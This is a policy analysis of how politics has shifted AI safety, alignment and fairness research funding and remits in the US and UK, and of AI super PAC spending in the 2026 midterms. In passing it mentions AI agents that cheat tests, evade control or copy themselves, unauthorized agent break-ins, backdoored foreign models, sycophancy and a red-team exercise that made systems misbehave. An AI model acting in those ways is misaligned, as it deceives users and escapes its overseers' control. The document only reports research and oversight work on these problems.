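Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that succeeded Sunak's, renamed the British body the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) said it would not focus on "issues such as bias or freedom of speech". His department would deal with those through other programmes, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a competition for ways to reduce discrimination by AI. Kyle said the new name matched what the public expected, and he pointed to a clear rise over the previous 18 months in the AI capabilities that matter most to national security. A new team would work with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

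Kyle kept loss of control in the remit. His letter cites a warning in an international scientific report that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

The timing suggested another motive. Fortune (2025) noted that Kyle's language closely resembled that of Vice President JD Vance, who had told a summit in Paris a few days earlier not to be too risk-averse about AI. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said its focus had been on security from the start. The 2024 tests mostly support his claim, but the founding paper does not. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, objected to the change.

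Sorting between British parties can't explain the change in the AI Security Institute's remit, since a Conservative government put bias into it and a Labour government took it out. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, may have wanted to please Washington, but nobody involved has said so, and AI capabilities really had risen. Work on bias moved elsewhere in the department but didn't get comparable resources. The Fairness Innovation Challenge offered up to £400,000 when it opened in 2023, while the institute had £66 million for 2025/26 and could test leading models before their release.

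### Three names for the American centre

NIST sent new terms to the institute's outside partners in early March 2025, according to Biometric Update's *As Trump’s AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked*. Wired's report, republished as EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, describes the changes. NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of partners and asked them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". It also dropped work on authenticating content, tracing its origin and labelling synthetic material, which helps people detect fakes.

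"Safety" and "fairness" disappeared from the agreement together. Much of the work on safety continued under the name of security, but work on fairness between groups of people did not continue under a new name, because "ideological bias" refers to political slant.

Activists were interested in the same vocabulary. On 7 March the Alliance Defending Freedom (2025), a conservative Christian legal group, requested the institute's Biden-era documents containing terms such as "misinformation", "harmful bias" or any form of "homogenize". The last term appears in a risk category in NIST's 2024 guidance on generative AI, "harmful bias or homogenization". The request resembles the campaign against misinformation researchers, which also involved demands for documents. There is no evidence that the request caused the new agreement, which went out at about the same time.

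In June 2025 the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The centre would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also assess foreign models for backdoors (hidden ways to make a model misbehave) and represent American interests against burdensome foreign rules.

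In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Chris MacKenzie of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation called the change a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name and a sign of support from both parties. He was right about the tests for weapons and hacking. But the new remit has no equivalent to "individual rights", and the word "demonstrable" gives officials a reason to leave out dangers that nobody can yet measure, which could include permanent loss of control as well as slow social harms.

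The next change was to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide companies use to find and reduce the risks of their systems. WBHM's *Trump’s new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* reported in July 2025 that the White House planned to remove references to DEI, climate change and misinformation from the federal guidelines. The planned removals did not include harmful bias, which the 2023 framework lists as something a trustworthy system must manage, so a company could follow an edited version and still test its hiring software for discrimination.

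The centre got its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in autumn 2026, after Trump replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate. The remit on NIST's CAISSI page is almost word for word the one from June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI", so the new name is weak evidence that the research has changed.

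### What they test now

The AI Security Institute publishes a list of its research areas, and NIST gives the American centre's remit and recent publications. These sources and Kyle's letter allow a rough comparison of the two bodies.

| Failure mode or misuse | American centre | British institute |
|---|---|---|
| Help with cyberattacks | Yes | Yes |
| Help with chemical or biological weapons | Yes | Yes |
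| Backdoors and hidden influence in foreign models | Yes, a main task | Tests models from any country, but no separate heading |
| Safeguards that users can break | Part of security work | Yes |
| Agents that cheat, evade control or copy themselves | Research on cheating in tests and on responding to incidents | Yes, under alignment, control and autonomy |
| Manipulating or flattering users | Not listed | Yes, under human influence |
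| Fraud and child sexual abuse material | Not listed | Yes |
| Discrimination | Not listed | Excluded in 2025 |

The table has no row for misinformation because neither body uses it as a heading, though the British work on influence overlaps with it. The institute defines that area as the risk of AI being used "to manipulate, persuade, deceive, or imperceptibly influence humans". In April 2026 it published a study on reducing sycophancy.

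FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the data company Scale AI published a test it had developed with the American centre. The test is meant to help government agencies judge a model's chemistry risks.

### Small budgets and a centre without a head

Funding differs greatly between the two countries. The British institute had £66 million in 2025/26, and DSIT (2025) planned £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30. The institute's website still lists £66 million. A flat budget will buy less each year as prices rise, but it gives researchers several years of predictable funding.

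Congress gave the American centre up to $10 million for 2026, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It had allowed the same amount in 2024, under Biden, so Republicans did not impose the centre's low funding.

Republicans in Congress have tried to strengthen the federal AI security center. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously to advance a bill that would put the center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill, from the Republican Jay Obernolte, would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, though Congress would have to appropriate the money separately. Obernolte called that amount insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right amount. Two Republicans and two Democrats had introduced a Senate bill, *To establish artificial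 intelligence standards, metrics, and evaluation tools* (2026), in February.

The administration has treated the centre less steadily. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November, reports that a new director lost the job within days of being hired in April. The successor resigned after a few months, leaving the head of NIST as acting director. In August, members of Congress asked why the centre had stopped publishing its model assessments. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices.

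Some critics fear that officials will soften or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that being closer to Trump could bring the centre attention and money. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Trump's science adviser and national cyber director. NIST's list of the centre's work now includes guidance on responding to incidents during training and testing, and a draft on measuring how much AI helps its users, open for comment until February 2027. The centre therefore seems to have resumed publishing, though a guide to methods is less awkward for a company than an evaluation of its model.

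In July 2026 the president's senior science adviser told Congress that federal research funding as a whole would decline in 2027, according to Kovac (2026), *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*. The $5 billion in that title is for using AI in science, which is different from studying how AI fails.

### Foundations and companies

The largest private programmes have different purposes, and their totals cover different periods.

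| Programme | Sum and date | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy | About $40 million offered over five months, February 2025 | 21 areas of technical safety research, including control of misaligned models |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million for 27 projects, February 2025 | The science of testing and understanding AI safety |
| Humanity AI | $500 million promised over five years, October 2025 | Democracy, education, culture, labour and security |
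| Alignment Project | £27 million in total, with a first group of 60 projects, February 2026 | Preventing harm from misaligned AI |

Humanity AI is a coalition of ten foundations, including MacArthur, Ford and Mozilla. Its pledge of $100 million a year covers much more than research. Schmidt Sciences is the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and his wife Wendy.

Britain's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, but much of the money comes from elsewhere. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, and other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Schmidt Sciences. According to the institute's *Our priority research areas*, projects should either prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, or design systems that don't attempt them. A project on fairness would qualify only if it connected fairness to one of those aims.

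Companies spend far more on their own teams than they give away, but they don't publish the amounts, and their public promises are unreliable guides to what they spend. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured to a team working on the alignment of superintelligent systems. The team broke up in May 2024 after both its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, complained that the team had struggled to get computing power and that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. Biden was president throughout, so one of the best-known setbacks for alignment research at a frontier lab looks like a result of commercial competition.

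In October 2025 OpenAI's nonprofit foundation announced a $25 billion commitment, initially split between health research and making society more resilient to AI. A tenth of that would exceed everything in the table, but the foundation did not say in its announcement how much would go to alignment.

### Do donors divide by party?

The donors behind alignment research and those behind research on present harms mostly lean left. Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main funder, has given tens of millions of dollars to help Democratic presidential candidates. Schmidt has also long supported Democrats, and conservatives generally regard Ford and MacArthur as liberal foundations. The two groups of donors differ more in background than in party. Technology fortunes fund much of the work on loss of control, while older foundations with a history of funding civil rights and the arts fund more of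 the work on democracy and labour.

Elon Musk, who is now on the political right, was once a large donor to the alignment field. In 2015 he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute to start a grants programme on AI safety. Today it is hard to find a conservative foundation that funds alignment research on the scale of Coefficient Giving, even though conservative voters worry about extinction from AI. The technology investors allied with Trump spend their political money on elections.

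A donor's party does not show why the donor chose a topic. Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015, before Trump was president and long before there was a partisan gap to respond to. In 2023 it and the National Science Foundation, a federal agency, set up a $20 million programme on the safety of machine learning systems.

### Did private money replace the cancelled grants?

In 2025 the Spencer, Kapor, William T. Grant and Sloan foundations offered awards of up to $25,000 to researchers whose NSF education grants the government had cancelled. By Griffin's figures, the cancelled grants in the NSF's education department averaged just over $1 million, so a researcher might have recovered 2% or 3% of a grant's original value. That could keep an assistant employed for a few months or pay for finishing a dataset.

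Humanity AI is better placed to help, because misinformation fits under democracy, one of its subjects. But its members announced it six months after the first cancellations and did not describe it in the announcement as a replacement. In June 2026, Grant Witness estimated that $762 million was left unspent on cancelled grants, which is more than the coalition has promised for all its subjects over five years. Donors to alignment research had little to replace, because the NSF's rule did not cover the topics they fund.

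Private money may therefore have widened the difference between the fields. Misinformation researchers lost federal grants and partly replaced them, while alignment researchers kept their main private funder and gained the Alignment Project. This could have happened even if no donor had a political motive.

### What researchers publish

The available counts of papers combine several subjects, so a rise in work on jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) could hide a fall in work on fairness. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, found that research on AI safety grew by 315% between 2017 and 2022 but still made up only about 2% of AI research. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 counted 1,278 papers on responsible AI at leading conferences in 2024, up from 992 the year before.

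*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares safety and reliability research from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with research from six American universities. It draws on 1,178 safety and reliability papers, selected from 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies' research had become increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while their attention to problems that appear once a product is in use, such as biased answers, had declined. Misinformation and persuasive or addictive features were among the neglected areas.

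The papers in that study end two months after Trump returned to office, and most research takes longer than that to write and publish, so companies must have started to lose interest in bias earlier, under Biden. Some may have seen a backlash coming, especially after Google's trouble with its image generator in February 2024. But companies also had powerful models to release, and alignment methods such as training on human ratings made those models more useful to customers.

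*Mind the Gap!* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) maps co-authorship across 6,442 papers on safety or ethics, presented at 12 machine learning and language conferences between 2020 and 2025. More than 80% of collaborations stayed within either the safety or the ethics community. About 5% of papers accounted for over 85% of the links between the two, and removing a few well-connected people from the network made the separation much sharper.

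Bristow and colleagues showed that AI ethics and safety researchers share many beliefs, but the two groups seldom write papers together. This separation is an important qualification to the view that the division between them is a false binary. It lets a funder withdraw from one group without doing much immediate damage to the other. It also makes it harder for a fairness researcher who loses a grant to move into alignment, which has more funding.

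Ethics and safety researchers already had grievances over money and jobs before 2025. Bristow and colleagues describe ethics researchers' complaints that safety researchers were better at recruiting students and placing sympathetic people in influential positions. Ethics researchers also said that companies had punished some people for raising present harms and later invested heavily in the safety camp's concerns. The researchers in these disputes mostly did not belong to opposing political parties.

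### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Critics of research on catastrophic risk often argue that it distracts people from harms that are already happening. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three preregistered online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, they randomly assigned people to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present effects on society, or emphasized its benefits.

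People who read about AI catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms. In every condition, participants worried much more about immediate problems such as bias and misinformation than about extinction.

This is good evidence against the distraction argument as a claim about public opinion, but much weaker evidence about budgets, where the two subjects do compete. Headlines read once in a survey may also affect people differently from years of news coverage. Still, anyone who thinks extinction warnings have caused the decline of fairness research needs to show that this happened through funders or employers, because it does not seem to happen through the public.

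### Have researchers changed topics out of fear?

In the clearest reported case of political caution, NIST finished a study of AI vulnerabilities but never published it. In October 2024, at a security conference in Virginia, researchers spent two days attacking AI systems in an exercise that NIST helped organize. They found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, including by producing misinformation and leaking personal data. People familiar with the study told Wired that officials withheld it to avoid a conflict with the incoming administration, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*.

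A former NIST employee compared the episode to the suppression of research on climate change and tobacco, but said that releasing such studies had been very difficult under Biden too. The following July, Trump's AI plan called for the same kind of exercise, so if the account is right, officials suppressed work that the new government turned out to want. The sources were anonymous, and NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

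Surveys of scientists measure general fear better than they measure changes in research topic. In 2024 the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, surveyed 6,269 academics at 55 American colleges, and 35% said they had recently toned down something they wrote to avoid controversy. The survey took place before Trump's second term, and the controversy they wanted to avoid could have come from students or colleagues on the left. In March 2025 three-quarters of the more than 1,600 scientists who answered a poll by the journal *Nature* said they were considering leaving the United States. Readers chose whether to answer, so upset readers were probably overrepresented.

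Neither survey covered whether AI researchers had renamed or abandoned a project, and no other published survey seems to have done so. The NSF's cancellations and the wording of NIST's partner agreement gave researchers good reason to rename or abandon projects, but they don't show how many did.

### Do partisan gaps predict what loses money?

If partisan sorting among voters drives research priorities, research on the harms with the widest partisan gaps should have lost the most federal support after the change of government in 2025.

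| Harm | Gap in opinion | Federal support since 2025 | Published research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 10 points on AI screening job applications, an indirect measure | Gone from the American centre's remit; DEI cuts may have included some grants | Declining attention at five large companies up to March 2025 |
| Misinformation | 20 points on political leaders' use of AI | The NSF cancelled grants and stopped funding some work | No separate count; research on persuasion continues |
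| Job loss | 17 points | No similar cut; both parties sponsor a bill to collect more data | No separate count |
| Children | −6 points, on young people's thinking | Some federal money for research on chatbots and suicide | No separate count |
| Loss of control | 17 points between liberals and conservatives, on human extinction | Small budget, but unanimous committee support for the American centre | Growing concentration on alignment and testing at the same companies |

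The research cuts did not track how sharply each harm divides the public along party lines. Job loss and extinction are about as divisive as misinformation, but the government has not campaigned against research on either. Discrimination has a smaller measured gap, yet it was dropped from the remit. Five harms with imperfect measures are too few to establish a correlation, and some of the polls came after the cuts, but this pattern does not support the explanation that divisions among voters drove the cuts.

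Politicians' statements and actions are a much better guide to which research gets funded than voters' opinions are. Before any funding changed, Republican officials had described misinformation research as censorship and work on discrimination as left-wing ideology, but they had made no similar accusation against testing AI models for chemical weapons risks. Trump called warnings about AI catastrophe a hoax only in September 2026, too late to affect the grants and remits of 2025. If politicians' views matter most, the American centre's future is less secure than its record suggests, whatever Republican voters think.

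A comparison within NIST strengthens the political explanation. One small centre there kept testing for hacking and weapons but removed fairness from its partners' agreement. A wish to save money would not explain the removal, since deleting a phrase saves nothing. The officials who ordered the changes also stated a political purpose, as the NSF did. The evidence that politics caused the change is therefore strong for discrimination and misinformation in federal programmes.

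The evidence that partisan sorting has influenced alignment research itself is weak. Companies were already concentrating on this research before Trump returned to office, and the field's private donors had chosen it years earlier. His administration's preference for "demonstrable risks" may have favoured tests of dangerous abilities over more speculative work, but nobody has measured such an effect.

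### Capability gains and the incidents of 2026

Even without partisan motives, a government might have moved money towards research on cyberattacks and loss of control. The AI Security Institute measures the length of the hacking tasks that models can finish without help. That length has been doubling every few months, the doubling has sped up, and recent models have exceeded the trend. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks. When a danger grows this fast, an institute with a fixed budget has good reason to move staff to it from work on other dangers.

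Researchers also have new failures by AI agents to study, such as the unauthorized break-ins of 2026. OpenAI's test based on the Hugging Face incident and the American centre's guidance on incidents both deal with such failures, and no political party had to ask for either.

The incidents came more than a year after Britain excluded bias in February 2025 and NIST rewrote its agreement in March 2025, which limits what they can explain. AI capabilities were already visibly rising in early 2025, and Kyle cited that rise. It explains Britain's new work on crime and hacking fairly well, but it explains less well why Britain excluded bias by name. It explains almost nothing about NIST's vocabulary, because a model's skill at hacking is no reason to remove "AI fairness" from a list of useful expertise.

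Capability gains don't reduce the need for research on discrimination either. Employers, insurers and public agencies give more decisions to AI as it improves, so a bias in one model can affect more people. Better models may also be less biased, but researchers could establish that only by continuing to test them.

The evidence isn't enough to tell how much of the shift has political causes and how much has technical ones. Papers published in 2026 often come from grants awarded before the cuts, so the full effect on output may not appear until 2027 or later. Company budgets are secret, and the published counts of papers don't separate all five harms or extend to the end of 2026. Counting papers by topic before and after April 2025, and comparing American researchers who relied on the NSF with British or Canadian researchers, would remove much of the doubt, because both groups saw the same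 models improve.

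## Should alignment advocates avoid taking sides?

AI safety advocates want governments to act on the dangers that alignment researchers study, but they disagree about how to treat the two parties. Some want to stay out of party politics, while others care more about keeping AI safety separate from every other cause. Still others welcome partisan pressure or would focus most of their effort on Republicans. Many researchers also donate or campaign, so the approach they choose could affect how politicians receive their findings.

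### Staying out of party politics

Supporters of neutrality worry that if one party came to oppose AI safety completely, it could block any law that needed its votes. They want Republicans and Democrats to issue joint statements, companies to share incident reports in a confidential database like the one used in aviation, and experts to agree on standards before politicians start fighting over them. They would also keep some distance from AI ethics, without appearing hostile to it, because they think the public sees it as left-wing.

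The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones distinguish issues that a few agencies, committees and interest groups manage quietly from issues that become public fights, where policy can change suddenly. Gun control became a public fight after 1977, when the National Rifle Association shifted its focus from hunting and marksmanship to defending the right to bear arms.

One party can block AI laws because most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thought Democrats might have 56 seats after the midterms. They would then need four Republicans and President Trump's signature. But a party rarely opposes everything. Many Republicans and Democrats still agree on some gun restrictions, such as keeping guns from people under domestic violence restraining orders.

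It is much less clear that advocates can still keep AI safety out of party politics, because they don't control how politicians and political groups treat it. Trump has called the warnings a hoax, while Trahan treats the midterm results as support for AI rules and wants her party to act on them before the next presidential election. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that a group backed by David Sacks planned to score members of Congress on their support for Trump's AI agenda. Keeping the issue quiet also has a drawback, because it would leave AI companies among the few interest groups managing it.

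### Avoiding other causes

Another rule would let alignment advocates take political positions on AI but not on unrelated issues. Its supporters accept that licences for AI developers, limits on computing power and treaties are political. They object when people who say AI could kill everyone also campaign on housing, immigration or the Middle East. They compare this to an astronomer who discovers an asteroid heading for Earth and keeps posting about zoning reform, which may lead listeners to see the asteroid as just another political cause.

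This is plausible, but its supporters haven't measured how much trust advocates lose by commenting on side issues. They attribute part of the partisan divide over climate to activists' habit of commenting on everything. Heninger instead emphasizes the climate movement's alliance with Democrats and its costly proposals. Researchers could test the idea by giving people the same warning about AI from two advocates, only one of whom also comments on immigration.

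The rule is also hard to apply because people disagree about what counts as a separate cause. Someone who expects AI catastrophe to begin with a few people gaining extreme power will see corporate power as part of the same problem. Some critics on the left argue that avoiding the left made safety-minded people too trusting of commercial motives, so they joined frontier labs and helped them race. Taking up other causes can also bring allies. Many opponents of data centres care mainly about electricity bills and land, and any safety campaign that wanted their help would have to talk about those issues.

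### Using partisan pressure

*AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (garrison, 2026) makes the most direct case against neutrality. It argues that a politician who adopts a popular policy looks better, and the policy looks no worse. Trump retreated on tariffs and on his crackdown in Minneapolis under intense partisan criticism, because both were unpopular. Republican attacks on President Biden's border policy did not make him want a looser one. When Bernie Sanders came out against Flock cameras, which read number plates, many right-wing users insulted him but shared his view.

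AI rules are popular enough with voters for the argument to apply. But the examples are selective, and turmoil in the bond market also pushed Trump to pause his tariffs. Climate change is a strong counterexample, because Republicans became more sceptical of the science when they saw Democratic politicians endorse it.

Both findings could be true, since garrison mainly wants to influence a president and the climate experiment measured voters. Partisan pressure could win a concession from Trump and still leave Republican voters more suspicious of AI safety for years. Garrison calls for funding right-wing groups as well, arguing that few would refuse money because the donor also funds the left, but concedes that getting Trump to do something he thinks will hurt the stock market would be exceedingly difficult.

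### Concentrating on the right

Some advocates want to stop courting the left and spend that time on Republican politicians. They argue that voters in both parties dislike AI about equally, so only politicians are split on the issue, and that little can happen without support from the party that holds the presidency.

Advocates who avoid taking sides are partly right about voters. Most people in both parties worry about AI, but liberals and conservatives now differ more in how much they fear it could end humanity. Some Republicans are worth talking to, including Senator Josh Hawley and the Senate leader, John Thune, who both worked on proposals for government testing of AI.

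The argument about power has weakened since November, because Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. They have not agreed on what they want from AI policy, and Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, expect them to split because many different types of Democrats won. Advocates who ignored the left would have no say in whether those Democrats choose testing, a ban on superintelligence or limits on data centres.

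### What AI money did in the midterms

Super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates, tried several of these approaches in 2026. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes two main networks, each with one arm for Republicans and one for Democrats. Leading the Future, funded by venture capitalists and OpenAI's president, wants light regulation and a single set of federal rules. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

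Two smaller groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, attacked candidates they saw as friendly to the AI industry. Rob Flaherty, one of Tomorrow Together's two leaders, worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign. ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026) describes a Democratic effort to find ways to address voters' concerns about AI before the 2028 presidential election.

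AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million by 6 November, according to Gage. Supporters of stronger rules spent $44.4 million of that and the industry side $27.9 million. Stan, using a different tracker, gives a total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Committees had until 3 December to file their post-election reports, which could change both totals.

Some larger figures measure other things. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million that AI companies and wealthy individuals gave to political groups, whether or not the groups had spent it. The $250 million figure in White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) includes cryptocurrency super PACs, which spent far more than the AI ones.

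| Group | What it did | General election result |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Backed candidates in both parties | Won safe seats and Florida's 25th district; lost in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina |
| Public First | Backed candidates in both parties | Its Democrats won; most of its Republicans lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Attacked six Republicans | All six lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | Attacked four Republicans and one Democrat | All five lost |

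Anthropic's money reached these races indirectly, if at all. By Gage's count, the company gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, and Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred its gifts from being spent on elections. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and some of its researchers donated directly to the super PACs.

AI super PACs can back both parties and still fund them unequally or pay for ads that deepen the divide between them. In the first quarter of 2026, Public First's bipartisan super PAC sent $740,000 to its Democratic arm and $300,000 to its Republican one, according to Axios. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found that Leading the Future's Democratic arm praised a Utah candidate who "fought back against MAGA", while another ad called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior".

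### Why the results are hard to interpret

Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, by some measures their best result since the Watergate scandal of the 1970s. In a year like that, the Democrats a network backed would win and the Republicans it backed would lose, even if its advertising had no effect.

The record of 11 defeats is also less impressive than it sounds. Both groups attacked Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio, so they had only ten different targets, nine of them Republicans. Guardrails Alliance began its push against industry-backed candidates in competitive districts only a month before the election, when it could already see who was vulnerable (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*). Suppose each of the nine Republicans already had an 80% chance of losing. All nine would lose about 13% of the time if their races were independent,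 and more often if a wave against Republicans hurt them all. Such a wave can't explain the defeat of the one Democrat, Jimmy Gomez of California, but a single race is weak evidence.

Florida's 25th district gives a rare direct comparison of the two networks. The industry's network, Leading the Future, backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who beat Scott Singer, the Republican backed by the safety network, Public First. Party probably mattered more in that race than either network's position on AI.

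Primaries are better evidence because the candidates belong to the same party. The largest fight was in New York's 12th district, where Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, sought the Democratic nomination. Sledge found that the two networks spent $21.3 million on Bores, 42% of all their spending on primaries. Public First's side spent more, but Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Neither network got much for its money, since Public First's candidate lost and Leading the Future defeated him without electing an opponent of regulation.

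The industry's win rate depends on which races count as competitive. Gage lists three competitive general elections that Leading the Future lost, while Hashim counts only the one in South Carolina. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how safe seats can inflate a win rate. The crypto network Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

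People also disagree about how much AI influenced voters. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories partly to their use of voters' anxiety about AI. Hashim thinks AI decided votes only in certain local races and ballot measures. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but many of them might have voted the same way anyway.

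The results could still matter because of what politicians believe about them. Hashim expects members of Congress to be less afraid of industry money now. If Hashim is right, the groups that attacked industry-backed candidates may have gained influence even if their advertising changed few votes.

### Unexpected messengers

Some advocates hope that people will listen to politicians who break with their party on AI. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, tested a related idea on 1,983 American adults who identified as Democrats or Republicans. Each person chose a political issue, wrote down a position and discussed it with a chatbot for up to four exchanges. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot's party and, separately, whether it agreed with the person. In ordinary conversation, shared party and agreement usually go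 together, so it is hard to tell which one people are reacting to.

Chatbots that defied expectations had the clearest effects. Before the conversation, people rated their own party 47.5 points warmer than the other, on scales from 0 to 100. Talking to a chatbot from the other party that agreed with them reduced this gap by 5.3 points, compared with talking to one from their own party that agreed with them. It also reduced the gap they saw between the parties' positions on the issue by 9.6 points, from a starting average of 49.5. A chatbot from their own party that disagreed with them reduced the two gaps by less, 3.1 and 4.6 points, mainly because people felt colder towards their own party and further from its views.

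Participants' own positions did not change significantly. When 1,627 of them answered a second survey at least four weeks later, almost all the effects had disappeared. Participants also found the surprising conversations less satisfying than conversations with a chatbot that shared both their party and their opinion.

Among Republicans, only a Democratic chatbot that agreed with them made a significant difference. A Republican chatbot that disagreed with them did not, although a Democratic chatbot that disagreed with Democrats did. So this experiment does not support the hope that a Republican dissenter such as Hawley can change Republican minds about AI. The earlier experiments on vaccines and climate change were more encouraging about messages from a person's own side.

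Kim and colleagues' results are more relevant to preventing sorting than to persuading anyone. A Republican who already fears AI and hears a Democrat express the same fear may stop seeing the parties as far apart on the issue. Joint appearances by politicians who agree on little else, such as Sanders and Steve Bannon, might have that effect, but only if they were repeated. The participants talked to a chatbot, most often about the economy, so the results may not apply to real politicians discussing AI.

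### What each strategy would mean for researchers

Neutrality gives researchers the best chance of being heard by both parties, but it doesn't protect them from attack. The Election Integrity Partnership invited both parties' national committees to send it tips, and Republicans still subpoenaed its researchers. Political donations make neutrality harder to claim, because super PACs have to disclose their donors and a hostile senator could read out a researcher's contributions at a hearing. Staying quiet about unrelated causes does little harm to researchers' careers, though it means giving up some of their ordinary role as citizens.

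Access to government now depends on both parties. From January, Democrats will decide which witnesses congressional committees call, while Trump's appointees will run the federal agencies for two more years. A researcher who campaigns with Democrats might get more invitations to testify but lose the chance to work with the government's testing centre. One who deals only with Republicans could have the opposite problem.

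The strategies would also change which dangers researchers talk about in public. Republicans may respond more to backdoors in Chinese models, and Democrats to lost jobs, discrimination or corporate power. Choosing examples to suit an audience is normal, but it becomes a problem if it starts to determine which failures researchers study. Neutrality carries this risk too, because keeping a distance from AI ethics would discourage alignment researchers from working with that field on discrimination, and the two fields already seldom publish together.

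Advocacy groups risk less than researchers by being partisan, because their job is to win votes and nobody relies on them for impartial test results. Researchers have more to gain from reporting the same findings in the same terms to both parties, including findings that neither party wants. Courting only one party looks like the weakest strategy for anyone who wants a federal law before 2029, because the law would need Democratic votes in Congress and either Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.
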